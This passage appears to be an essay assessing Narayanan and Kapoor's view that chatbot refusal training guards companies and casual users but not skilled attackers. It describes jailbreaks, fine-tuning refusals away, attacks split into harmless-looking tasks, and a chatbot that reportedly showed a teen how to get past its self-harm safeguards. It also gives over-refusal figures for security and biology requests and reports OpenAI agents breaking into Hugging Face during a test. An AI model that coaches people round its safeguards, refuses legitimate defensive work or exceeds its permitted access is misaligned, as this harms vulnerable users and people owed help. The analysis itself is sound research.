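# Narayanan and Kapoor's view that refusal training protects products, not the public

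## Refusal training and what the two authors say about it

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decline requests its developer judges harmful, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued since 2023 that this training is quite useful to the companies that sell chatbots and to the ordinary people who use them. They think it does very little to stop people who intend harm and have some skill or money. In their view, the main protection against such people has to be at the point of attack, such as in an email scanner or a supplier's check on an order of synthetic DNA.

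### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A chatbot starts as a neural network, a large web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

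Pretraining produces a base model, which contains most of the information that the finished chatbot will use. A base model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. If someone types in a question, the model may answer it or may continue with a list of further questions, because such lists are also common on the internet.

Post-training turns the base model into something that converses. The developer usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or collect example prompts with good answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's own answers. In the common version, the developer trains a second model on these ratings to predict how people would score a new answer. The chatbot then produces many answers, the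 second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to favour the kinds of answer that score well. The ratings are a weak point because human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the 2025 edition of the same international report.

The same process produces refusals. Suppose raters compare two answers to a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wireless network, one that gives the steps and one that declines. If the developer's guidelines instruct raters to prefer the answer that declines, training makes the model more likely to decline that request and similar ones. Developers then add adversarial training, in which they devise attacks that elicit harmful answers and train the model to refuse those attacks too. They alternate between training and testing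 until the model meets their specification.

Refusal was not central to the method at first. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers reported that the people who labelled their training data had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. They were still exploring refusals, and expected that developers would probably want to adjust what a model refuses from one use to another, because some applications are riskier than others. They also warned that a model might over-generalise and refuse innocuous requests.

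A refusal learned in this way is a tendency spread across the model's weights, not a list of forbidden topics that an engineer could check. An unusual phrasing may fall outside what training covered, and an input that exploits this to get an answer the model was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. Refusal training also does not delete what the model learned in pre-training, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still reach that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues treat removing harmful material from the training text as a separate technique from refusal training, which is for models that may already have dangerous knowledge.

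### Refusals, filters and other protections

People seldom use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Companies add further protections to the system, and a user whose request is refused often cannot tell which protection caused the refusal.

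A filter is a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of the main one. Even if the main model writes a full answer to a harmful request, the filter can stop it before the user sees it. The report rates filters as very effective at reducing both accidental harm and misuse, where someone uses a model for a harmful or forbidden purpose. Filters need extra computing power, and some attacks still get past them.

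Account monitoring works more slowly. The company looks for signs of malicious use across a user's interactions and can cut that user off, although some misuse is hard to detect and enforcement sometimes affects legitimate safety researchers. Access limits apply before any of these measures, because they determine who may use the system. Under the safety framework of the South Korean company Naver, for example, certain risky systems are to be open only to authorised users.

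Filters, monitoring and access limits depend on the company controlling the computers that run the model, while learned refusals are in the model's weights, its trained parameters. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who downloads one gets its refusals too, and can try to train them away. They can also run the model without any filter or monitoring by the company. An objection to refusal training is therefore not necessarily an objection to the other protections, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat it as one.

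### The authors and their texts

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. He was a senior adviser on the *Second Key Update*. Kapoor is a doctoral candidate at the centre and a senior fellow at Mozilla.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the view in two essays for their newsletter, then called *AI Snake Oil*, and in two longer pieces for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The earliest, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, dates from December 2023 and has a third author, the philosopher Seth Lazar. It uses "model alignment" to mean technical methods that change the model itself so that it behaves as its developer wants. Refusal training is one of these methods. It argues that model alignment works well for everyday users, gives some help against amateurs, and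 is no strategy at all against capable adversaries.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, of March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it, and that defences against misuse must therefore lie mainly outside the model. They returned to this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a general essay on how they expect AI to affect society, which the Knight Institute published in April 2025. They expect the effects to come gradually, as they did with electricity and the internet. The essay's section on misuse is headed "The primary defenses against misuse must be located downstream of models", and in it they call the weakness of refusals inherent.

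The most recent of the four, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's risks make it an abnormal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss refusals in their reply, but they apply similar reasoning to government restrictions on which models companies may release. They define an intervention as more extraordinary the more it acts ahead of demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the ordinary process of government. They prefer resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. They grant that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

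Both authors have kept adjusting their position. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised some of their views on AI safety that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and described alignment as "only one part" of the portfolio of defences they favour.

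### What the view covers

The 2023 argument concerns RLHF, supervised fine-tuning and prompt crafting (steering a model through the wording of its instructions). Narayanan and colleagues explicitly excluded filters that use a different model. They also acknowledged that changes to pre-training could be more robust than anything done afterwards, though they might also hinder legitimate uses.

Within that scope, Narayanan and Kapoor credited alignment with a large success. They wrote that it had mostly stopped chatbots from producing toxic text for users who had done nothing to provoke it, which made chatbots fit to sell to consumers. Those users are part of the public, so it would be wrong to summarize the view as saying that refusal training protects only companies.

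They also saw value in refusal training against the casual adversary, an everyday user who sometimes tries to do harm but has little skill, money or patience. Their example is a teenager who generates dozens of abusive messages that seem to come from different people. Such a user depends on a finished product, and the company behind the product can add other defences. Refusals only have to make harm more laborious and strengthen those other defences, so they need not be unbreakable. The three authors judged refusal training harshly as a defence against adversaries who can write code or pay someone who can. For catastrophic risks, they advised readers not to rely on model alignment at all until "fundamental breakthroughs" produce new techniques.

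Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an isolated failure by a plain chatbot usually does little damage, much like one bad post on a social network. But they called it "extremely dubious" to rely mainly on alignment when a model has access to someone's email and documents. They expected alignment to become more important as AI systems gained autonomy.

The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, which for Narayanan and Kapoor includes cheating on homework as well as crime. They thought the argument applied less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks that feed a model deceptive input. They also made exceptions for material that is objectionable however it is used, which a model should refuse to produce. The most important example is sexual images of children, and another is copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

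Narayanan and Kapoor listed non-consensual intimate images among the exceptions until a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. They accepted the correction and added that many developers refuse all requests for nude images, which they considered a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify. This concession makes the value of a refusal depend partly on how much legitimate use it blocks, which varies by type of request.

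Neither later essay dismisses alignment. *AI safety is not a model property* says that aligning models is not useless, but that safety work has to be much broader. *AI as Normal Technology* states "We are not against model alignment", credits it with reducing harmful and biased outputs, and says that it can make misuse harder for casual wrongdoers.

### From broken refusals to missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor reached much the same conclusion in 2023 and 2024, but their reason changed. In 2023 they argued that adversaries could bypass or remove refusals. A government could train its own model. A scammer with a small budget could pay someone to fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model, and Narayanan and colleagues cited research suggesting that the same was possible with closed models. Other users could look for a jailbreak. Better training methods might prevent some of this,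 but they wouldn't stop a government from using its own model.

By March 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor were describing jailbreaks and similar tricks as "potentially fixable" and had turned to misuse that requires no such tricks. The request looks innocent, the model answers it as its developer intended, and the harm comes from what the user does next. Their standard example is a persuasive email, which can serve a marketing campaign or a fraud. The model doesn't have the facts that distinguish the two uses, so a stricter refusal policy would turn away honest users along with dishonest ones.

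If developers make jailbreaks rare, part of the 2023 argument weakens, but the 2024 argument is unaffected. The 2024 argument would be weaker if researchers found that dangerous projects usually include a step that is recognizably dangerous from the wording of the request, because a model could refuse that step and still help with the harmless ones.

The later argument also applies to protections that the earlier one set aside. A filter that reads a single request for an email has no more information than the model. But *AI safety is not a model property* argues that account monitoring is a far easier problem than alignment, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account instead of judging each alone, take as much time as the case needs, and sometimes use an attack that has already happened as evidence of what the user intended.

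In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor combine two arguments that don't fully fit together. They observe that refusals have proved "extremely brittle", call this limitation inherent and unlikely to be fixable, and give missing context as the fundamental problem. Missing context explains why a model will write an email for a fraudster, but not why an ordinary jailbreak works. When someone tricks a model into giving bomb-making instructions, the request is plainly harmful and the model needs no further facts to refuse it, so the failure lies in the training. Whether training can be made to withstand such tricks is a technical question, and Narayanan and Kapoor worded their view of it more cautiously in 2024 than in 2025.

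## What refusal training does for companies and their users

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that refusals stop people who set out to do harm. For everyone else, they think model alignment worked well enough to create an industry. Narayanan and colleagues point out that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could already do much of what people later used ChatGPT for, such as writing homework essays. But it repeated offensive stereotypes from its training text with very little prompting, sometimes just an unfinished sentence about two Muslims walking into a place. In their view, releasing a product like ChatGPT to ordinary consumers would have been "unthinkable" until 2021.

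In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. ChatGPT came out a couple of weeks later and stayed available. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to RLHF. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, since Galactica's output was nonsense as well as biased and the two products differed in more than their training.

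### Responsibility, incentives and cost

Alignment also changed who could be blamed for a bad answer. Users can still get a chatbot to produce abuse, but they usually have to work at it. Narayanan and colleagues think this lets developers "legitimately disclaim some measure of responsibility" for the output. They call it silly to blame the developer when a chatbot insults someone who tricked it into doing so.

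Companies look for faults through red teaming, which means attacking their own models before release. If testers find that a model gives out dangerous information, the company can train it to stop and so avoid bad press. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have an incentive not to look for problems that training cannot fix. Suppose a company built the best hacking tool it could from its own model, and the tool worked. The company could not prevent customers from doing the same, and it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model fit for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of testing, although they worry about outsiders' funding too.

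Companies still do some testing despite the incentive. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Iowa is suing the company partly over its testing of autonomous agents. If such suits succeed, companies may test more carefully or test less.

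Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people keep believing a model can be made safe in itself because "it would be convenient for everyone if it were true". Companies could establish that a model was safe enough to release, and researchers could work on safety with the technical methods they already have. Liability would also be clear, because a developer would pay only when its safety guarantee failed.

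Narayanan and Kapoor concede that without such a guarantee, nobody has a good account of how to divide liability for misuse. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They cite the principle of the least cost avoider, which places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. They don't expect this to be enough, so they also want downstream defences at the places attackers target.

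Those defences burden people who had no part in building the model. Any image or video might now be AI-generated, so everyone has to learn to judge what they see online without relying on how real it looks. Developers profit from the good uses. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers morally owe a share of the cost of the bad ones, but see no legal tool to make them pay it. This is awkward for their own position, because the defences they recommend shift the burden away from developers.

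### Chatbots and self-harm

In 2023, Narayanan and colleagues called the problem of toxic output "largely solved". A series of lawsuits filed since August 2025 concerns a different kind of harm to ordinary users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in spring 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death.

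According to figures from the case reported in Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. If those figures are right, the software detected much of the danger and the conversations continued anyway. The family also alleges that OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

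OpenAI has answered that Raine's death involved his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT (LexisNexis, *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death*). It has also objected that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of chats that need more context (*Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act (Carrier Management, 2025).

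The case is hard to classify as either accidental or deliberate harm. Raine got past the safeguards by recasting his requests, but the chatbot had suggested that workaround, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Narayanan and colleagues partly excused the developer on the assumption that jailbreaks do not happen by accident. That excuse is much weaker if the product showed the user how to bypass the safeguards.

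On the day of the suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, but it admitted that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A model might first point someone to a crisis line and then, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. OpenAI's filters had failed too, usually because they rated a message as less serious than it was. The family later alleged that the company had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before Raine's death, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time*. If they are right, part of the failure came from a business decision and not from a limit of the training.

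OpenAI has since reported progress. The Decoder reported its claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next, along with training in how to use them. On the company's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, and it built the tests from simulated conversations, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails people in distress. The company calls the problem "a difficult, long-term challenge".

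The litigation has grown quickly, and by December 2026 a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families mostly rely on product liability, and OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, so that law's stricter standards would not apply. A ruling for the families would provide part of the legal tool that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing in 2024, though it would cover harm to users more than misuse against third parties.

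Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about a harmful product. In effect, they are challenging marketing that alignment made possible. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

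Most of this is still allegation, and lawsuits cannot show how common such failures are among the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT. The narrow 2023 claim about unprovoked abuse still holds. Narayanan and colleagues also warned that RLHF is hard to get right and that some aligned chatbots had done harm. But their title claims protection against "accidental harms" in general, and OpenAI's own account of long conversations is enough to show that this was too broad.

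The cases also suggest that commercial interest and user safety can conflict. Offensive text drives customers away, so companies had good reason to remove it. But many people like a chatbot that agrees with them and seems to care. Raters may like it too, so RLHF can teach flattery as well as politeness. The Raine complaint, as quoted by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, alleges that OpenAI knew that "capturing users' emotional reliance meant market dominance". The Decoder describes the same dilemma for OpenAI, since the human-like conversation that attracts users can be risky for those in crisis.

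### Grok and the casual adversary

In their 2023 essay, Narayanan and colleagues were also optimistic about handling casual adversaries, because the maker of a finished product can back up its refusals with other defences. They suggested that the maker could, for instance, withhold settings that weaken the refusals, or scan for known jailbreaks and act against the accounts that use them. If all this failed, the maker would at worst have to review logs and block offenders, much as social networks do.

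Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became a test of this at the turn of 2026. Users of Musk's social network X could publicly ask Grok to alter a photograph, and many asked it to undress women and children. Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The New York Times (2026) counted images of every kind from Grok and found more than 4.4 million between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

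The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children, over 11 days from 29 December. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the approximately 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. The figure for children is less certain than the total because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample.

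The group counted pictures of people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised. It did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. An incident summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, which the estimate cannot support. Even if only a small fraction were, there would be many victims.

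Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added restrictions after the British prime minister called the situation disgusting. It also reports that Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok. After X restricted the feature again on 14 January, Engadget reported that the separate Grok app would apparently still undress real people in images. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

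These users fit the description of casual adversaries exactly, and they didn't need a jailbreak because the product complied with plain requests. If anything, the episode supports the view that refusals matter here, rather than showing that they break under pressure from amateurs. A firm refusal to undress people in photographs would have stopped most of these users, who had neither the skill nor the patience to go elsewhere.

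The Grok case does count against the assumption that a company with a product to protect will add safeguards. xAI acted after the outcry. By then, the fallback that Narayanan and colleagues had described as tolerable had let through millions of images. They had acknowledged that minor failures "can be harmful in the aggregate", and had suggested in a footnote that app stores could force companies to monitor misuse. Campaigners did call for app stores to remove Grok.

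### Adoption and competition between laboratories

GPT-3 and Galactica suggest that people will not accept a chatbot that produces bigotry unprovoked. Grok's record makes this less certain. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler, and it was back in service soon afterwards. Its users seem to have stayed, since it posted about 300,000 images in nine days that December, before the surge. But a short outburst is a smaller defect than GPT-3's constant tendency, and Grok is built into a social network that its owner controls. xAI survived a lapse in alignment, but that doesn't show it could have sold a model with no alignment at all.

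If alignment makes models sellable, it may also draw money into AI and speed up competition between the laboratories. This argument comes from people worried about the pace of AI progress, not from the essays of 2023 and 2024. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, replied to them in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that other researchers would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable, and that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate what models could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

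Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only thing that set it apart from GPT-3. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to its convenient chat interface, a better underlying model than GPT-3, and the public not having noticed how far the technology had come. Christiano thought people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

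Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of it, and Christiano accepted an effect of that size. Neither could measure how much later advanced AI would arrive if ChatGPT had not been released, but Christiano guessed one to four weeks and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen.

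Some evidence came within weeks, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that became hostile to users. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that imitation alone does not produce a chatbot a company can sell. A further reply attributed the behaviour to poor training data, which Habryka accepted as plausible. The dispute matters for the commercial history as well as for the race. If good imitation data would have been enough to make a sellable product, Narayanan and colleagues gave RLHF in particular too much credit. The dispute is less informative about refusals, because RLHF also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and neither Christiano nor Habryka tried to separate the commercial value of those skills from the value of declining a request.

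## Why the authors think refusals cannot stop deliberate misuse

### Attackers who can go elsewhere

A model's refusals affect only the people who use that model, and the governments and scammers in the 2023 argument can use a different one. Narayanan and colleagues noted that training a model was quickly getting cheaper, and that open-weight models retrained not to refuse were already public.

Narayanan and colleagues did not think a ban on new open-weight models would do much against scams or disinformation, even if every government enforced it, because the models already released were good enough for both. Writing text for a fake online shop, for example, doesn't require the best model.

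In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) reaches the same conclusion on computer security grounds. Removing a model's refusals barely reduces its usefulness. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, so one that resists alteration today may be altered later as techniques improve. Attackers who alter a model have to supply their own computers and accept results slightly worse than those of the best closed models.

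Kapoor and Narayanan put that gap at a few months at most in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Rescorla says the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically lagged by six months to a year, but notes that some recent releases are competitive on some tasks. A delay of this length doesn't hinder a scammer. It matters more in the search for software flaws, because defenders can use the time to fix them.

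Many attackers use the commercial products anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. One group of accounts behaved like hackers working for Chinese intelligence. Capable adversaries therefore encounter refusals more often than the 2023 argument implies, but refusals still don't stop them, partly because of what they ask for.

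### What the model cannot see

A typical phishing email tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to click a link. The malicious content is on the web page behind the link, not in the email's text, and the model that writes the email is not given that page. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails of this sort, tailored to a particular person. They concluded in *AI safety is not a model property* that the only way to make a model refuse to write all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

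Their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute extends the point from one email to a whole attack. An attacker might scan social media profiles, pick out people who reveal a lot about themselves, write to each of them, and then use the passwords they send back. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. The tasks become an attack through the way they are combined, and the attacker's own software handles that, sending the model one task at a time.

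OpenAI's investigators saw much the same thing. Accounts linked to Chinese intelligence asked for short, formally polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, then asked for changes of tone or regional wording. When the models refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious programs, the developer asked for harmless-looking components instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone". It found no sign that its models had given these people abilities they couldn't have got from public sources, so the models mostly saved them time. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may also use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so each company sees only part of the operation.

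Narayanan and Kapoor say that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions that come up along the way are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of giving a bioterrorist no help.

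Anthropic came close to doing this in June 2026, when it released its model Claude Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. A journalist triggered it by asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that good and bad uses are often hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. In August the company retrained the filter and cut the diversions by about 85 per cent.

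The improvement shows that a filter can be trained to distinguish a patient's question about lab results from laboratory research. Anthropic has not found a way to tell harmful professional research from harmless research by reading the request. It still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and it plans to serve researchers through programmes that check who they are. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that requests lack the context needed to identify misuse, although Anthropic did find a workable position between answering everything and refusing everything.

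Narayanan and Kapoor's third example is disinformation. Even if a developer trained a model never to write anything false, a propagandist could have it summarise real news stories accurately and add the misleading framing afterwards. They cite social media research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did.

### Why more context is not a simple remedy

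Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model could judge intent better if developers gave it extensive access to a user's personal information. But this would break the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its job. It would also create a new store of personal data for thieves to target. Similarly, reading every customer's private messages would be too great an intrusion just to catch a few fraudsters.

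Users can explain their requests, but the model has no way to check what they say. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which the student mentioned being authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers removed those statements, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent.

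Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreaks, since attackers make such claims too. Their count of refusals includes vague answers as well as outright refusals, and newer models may do better. The difficulty would remain even in a better model, because anyone can claim to be a security researcher. A company can verify the claim outside the conversation, as Anthropic proposes for biologists, without letting the model read anyone's email. Narayanan and Kapoor's privacy objection is much weaker against this arrangement.

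### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how missing context affects a refusal rule. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests for emails, of which 100 are for phishing. Its developer trains it to refuse suspicious requests, and the training works well. The model refuses 90 per cent of the phishing requests and only 1 per cent of the rest. That means it refuses 90 phishing requests and 9,999 honest ones, or about 111 honest requests for each phishing request. The fraudsters it refuses can still reword their requests, try another model or write the emails themselves.

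Even this rule requires phishing requests to look quite different from honest ones. Each group can be treated as a probability distribution over possible texts. If a rule depends only on the text, its refusal rates for the two groups can differ by no more than the share of the distributions that does not overlap. Such a rule can refuse 90 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of the other only if they overlap by 11 per cent or less. If the texts are indistinguishable, the two rates must be equal, so a model that refuses 90 of the 100 phishing requests will also refuse 899,910 honest ones.

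Reviewing a whole account can reveal an attacker when a single query can't. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, so the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and attackers send a certain type of query twice as often as honest users do. One such query raises the odds only to 2 to 9,999, far too low to justify a refusal. If the account sends 20 of them and each is independent evidence, the odds double 20 times, to about 105 to 1 that the account belongs to an attacker.

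This is the main reason Narayanan and Kapoor consider account review easier than alignment. They add that the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If attackers send each query only 1.1 times as often as honest users, 20 queries leave the odds at about 1 to 1,486. If attackers send the queries no more often than honest users, the odds don't change, however many queries there are. Twenty near-identical requests also provide less evidence than 20 independent ones.

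Attackers can also spread their work across accounts. OpenAI found a group of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to stick to one type of task. Dividing the 20 queries equally among four accounts would leave each at odds of 32 to 9,999, unless the company noticed that the accounts belonged together. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor said that companies had published too little to show how well monitoring worked. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish regular case studies, but these cover the attackers they caught and cannot show how many they missed.

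### Requests that a model should refuse anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text. These exceptions are consistent with their argument about context, because a model can assess such output without information about what the user will do with it.

Non-consensual intimate images, which Narayanan and Kapoor took off that list, are a harder case because the model cannot tell whether the person depicted consented. They support refusing nude images generally, at least in closed models, where a developer can try to enforce the refusal. In terms of the worked example, they accept a very high rate of wrongful refusals because those refusals do little harm compared with what victims would suffer.

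The same reasoning could apply to biology. If a mistake might contribute to a catastrophe, a company may reasonably turn away many honest researchers to stop one dangerous user. Anthropic gave this as its reason for blocking so much at first. Narayanan and Kapoor show that when good and bad requests look alike, refusing based on the text alone turns away honest users too. Whether that loss is acceptable has to be decided separately for each kind of harm.

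### Defences where the attack lands

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into downstream defences. For phishing, these are email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses, browser warnings, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and staff training. All predate chatbots and work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

The equivalent for software is to find and repair flaws before attackers use them. Google has added language models to its fuzzers, tools that feed a program unusual inputs to see what breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend AI-assisted testing to schools, hospitals and power grids, and to pay outside experts who report flaws in products beyond those of technology companies. Refusals can hinder this work. In the student competition, models refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help in making systems harder to attack.

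In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking who has access to dangerous materials, and using AI to assess new compounds. Rescorla also thinks that defences against biological weapons will largely have to be in the physical world, since nobody can restrict an open-weight model already in circulation.

Downstream defences also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, to rebuild the software until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing a new detection rule, because the attackers then had to spend time on new tools. Anthropic warns that attackers may now be able to adapt faster than defenders. The company caught this group through the group's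 use of Claude, which is a point in favour of monitoring by the model's host.

Rescorla is more pessimistic about software than Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2025 that powerful AI tools often favour defenders. He thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time, because they can find the same flaws as defenders and exploit them before repairs reach users. By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan also said they did not expect a smooth transition. Their programme needs money and coordination from many public bodies, and they admit that the US government has a poor record at this.

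To decide where defences are most urgent, Narayanan and Kapoor propose assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. By early 2024, they and a larger group of researchers had concluded that open-weight models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in non-consensual intimate images. The judgement about software flaws is now dated because models have become much better at finding them.

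Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the bypass had exposed no unique ability. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Comparing a model with others helps in judging a single bypass or release, but it can understate gradual change. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release will look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

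Narayanan and Kapoor would also change the purpose of red teaming. They think it is pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". They want outsiders to lead tests of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders have time to prepare. Testers would build complete attack tools, such as a system that carries out a hacking operation from the first search to the removal of traces, or a bot that can argue about politics persuasively over a long period. They acknowledge that building these tools raises an ethical problem, but point to the general view in computer security that it is worse if only attackers have them.

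### When the request gives the purpose away

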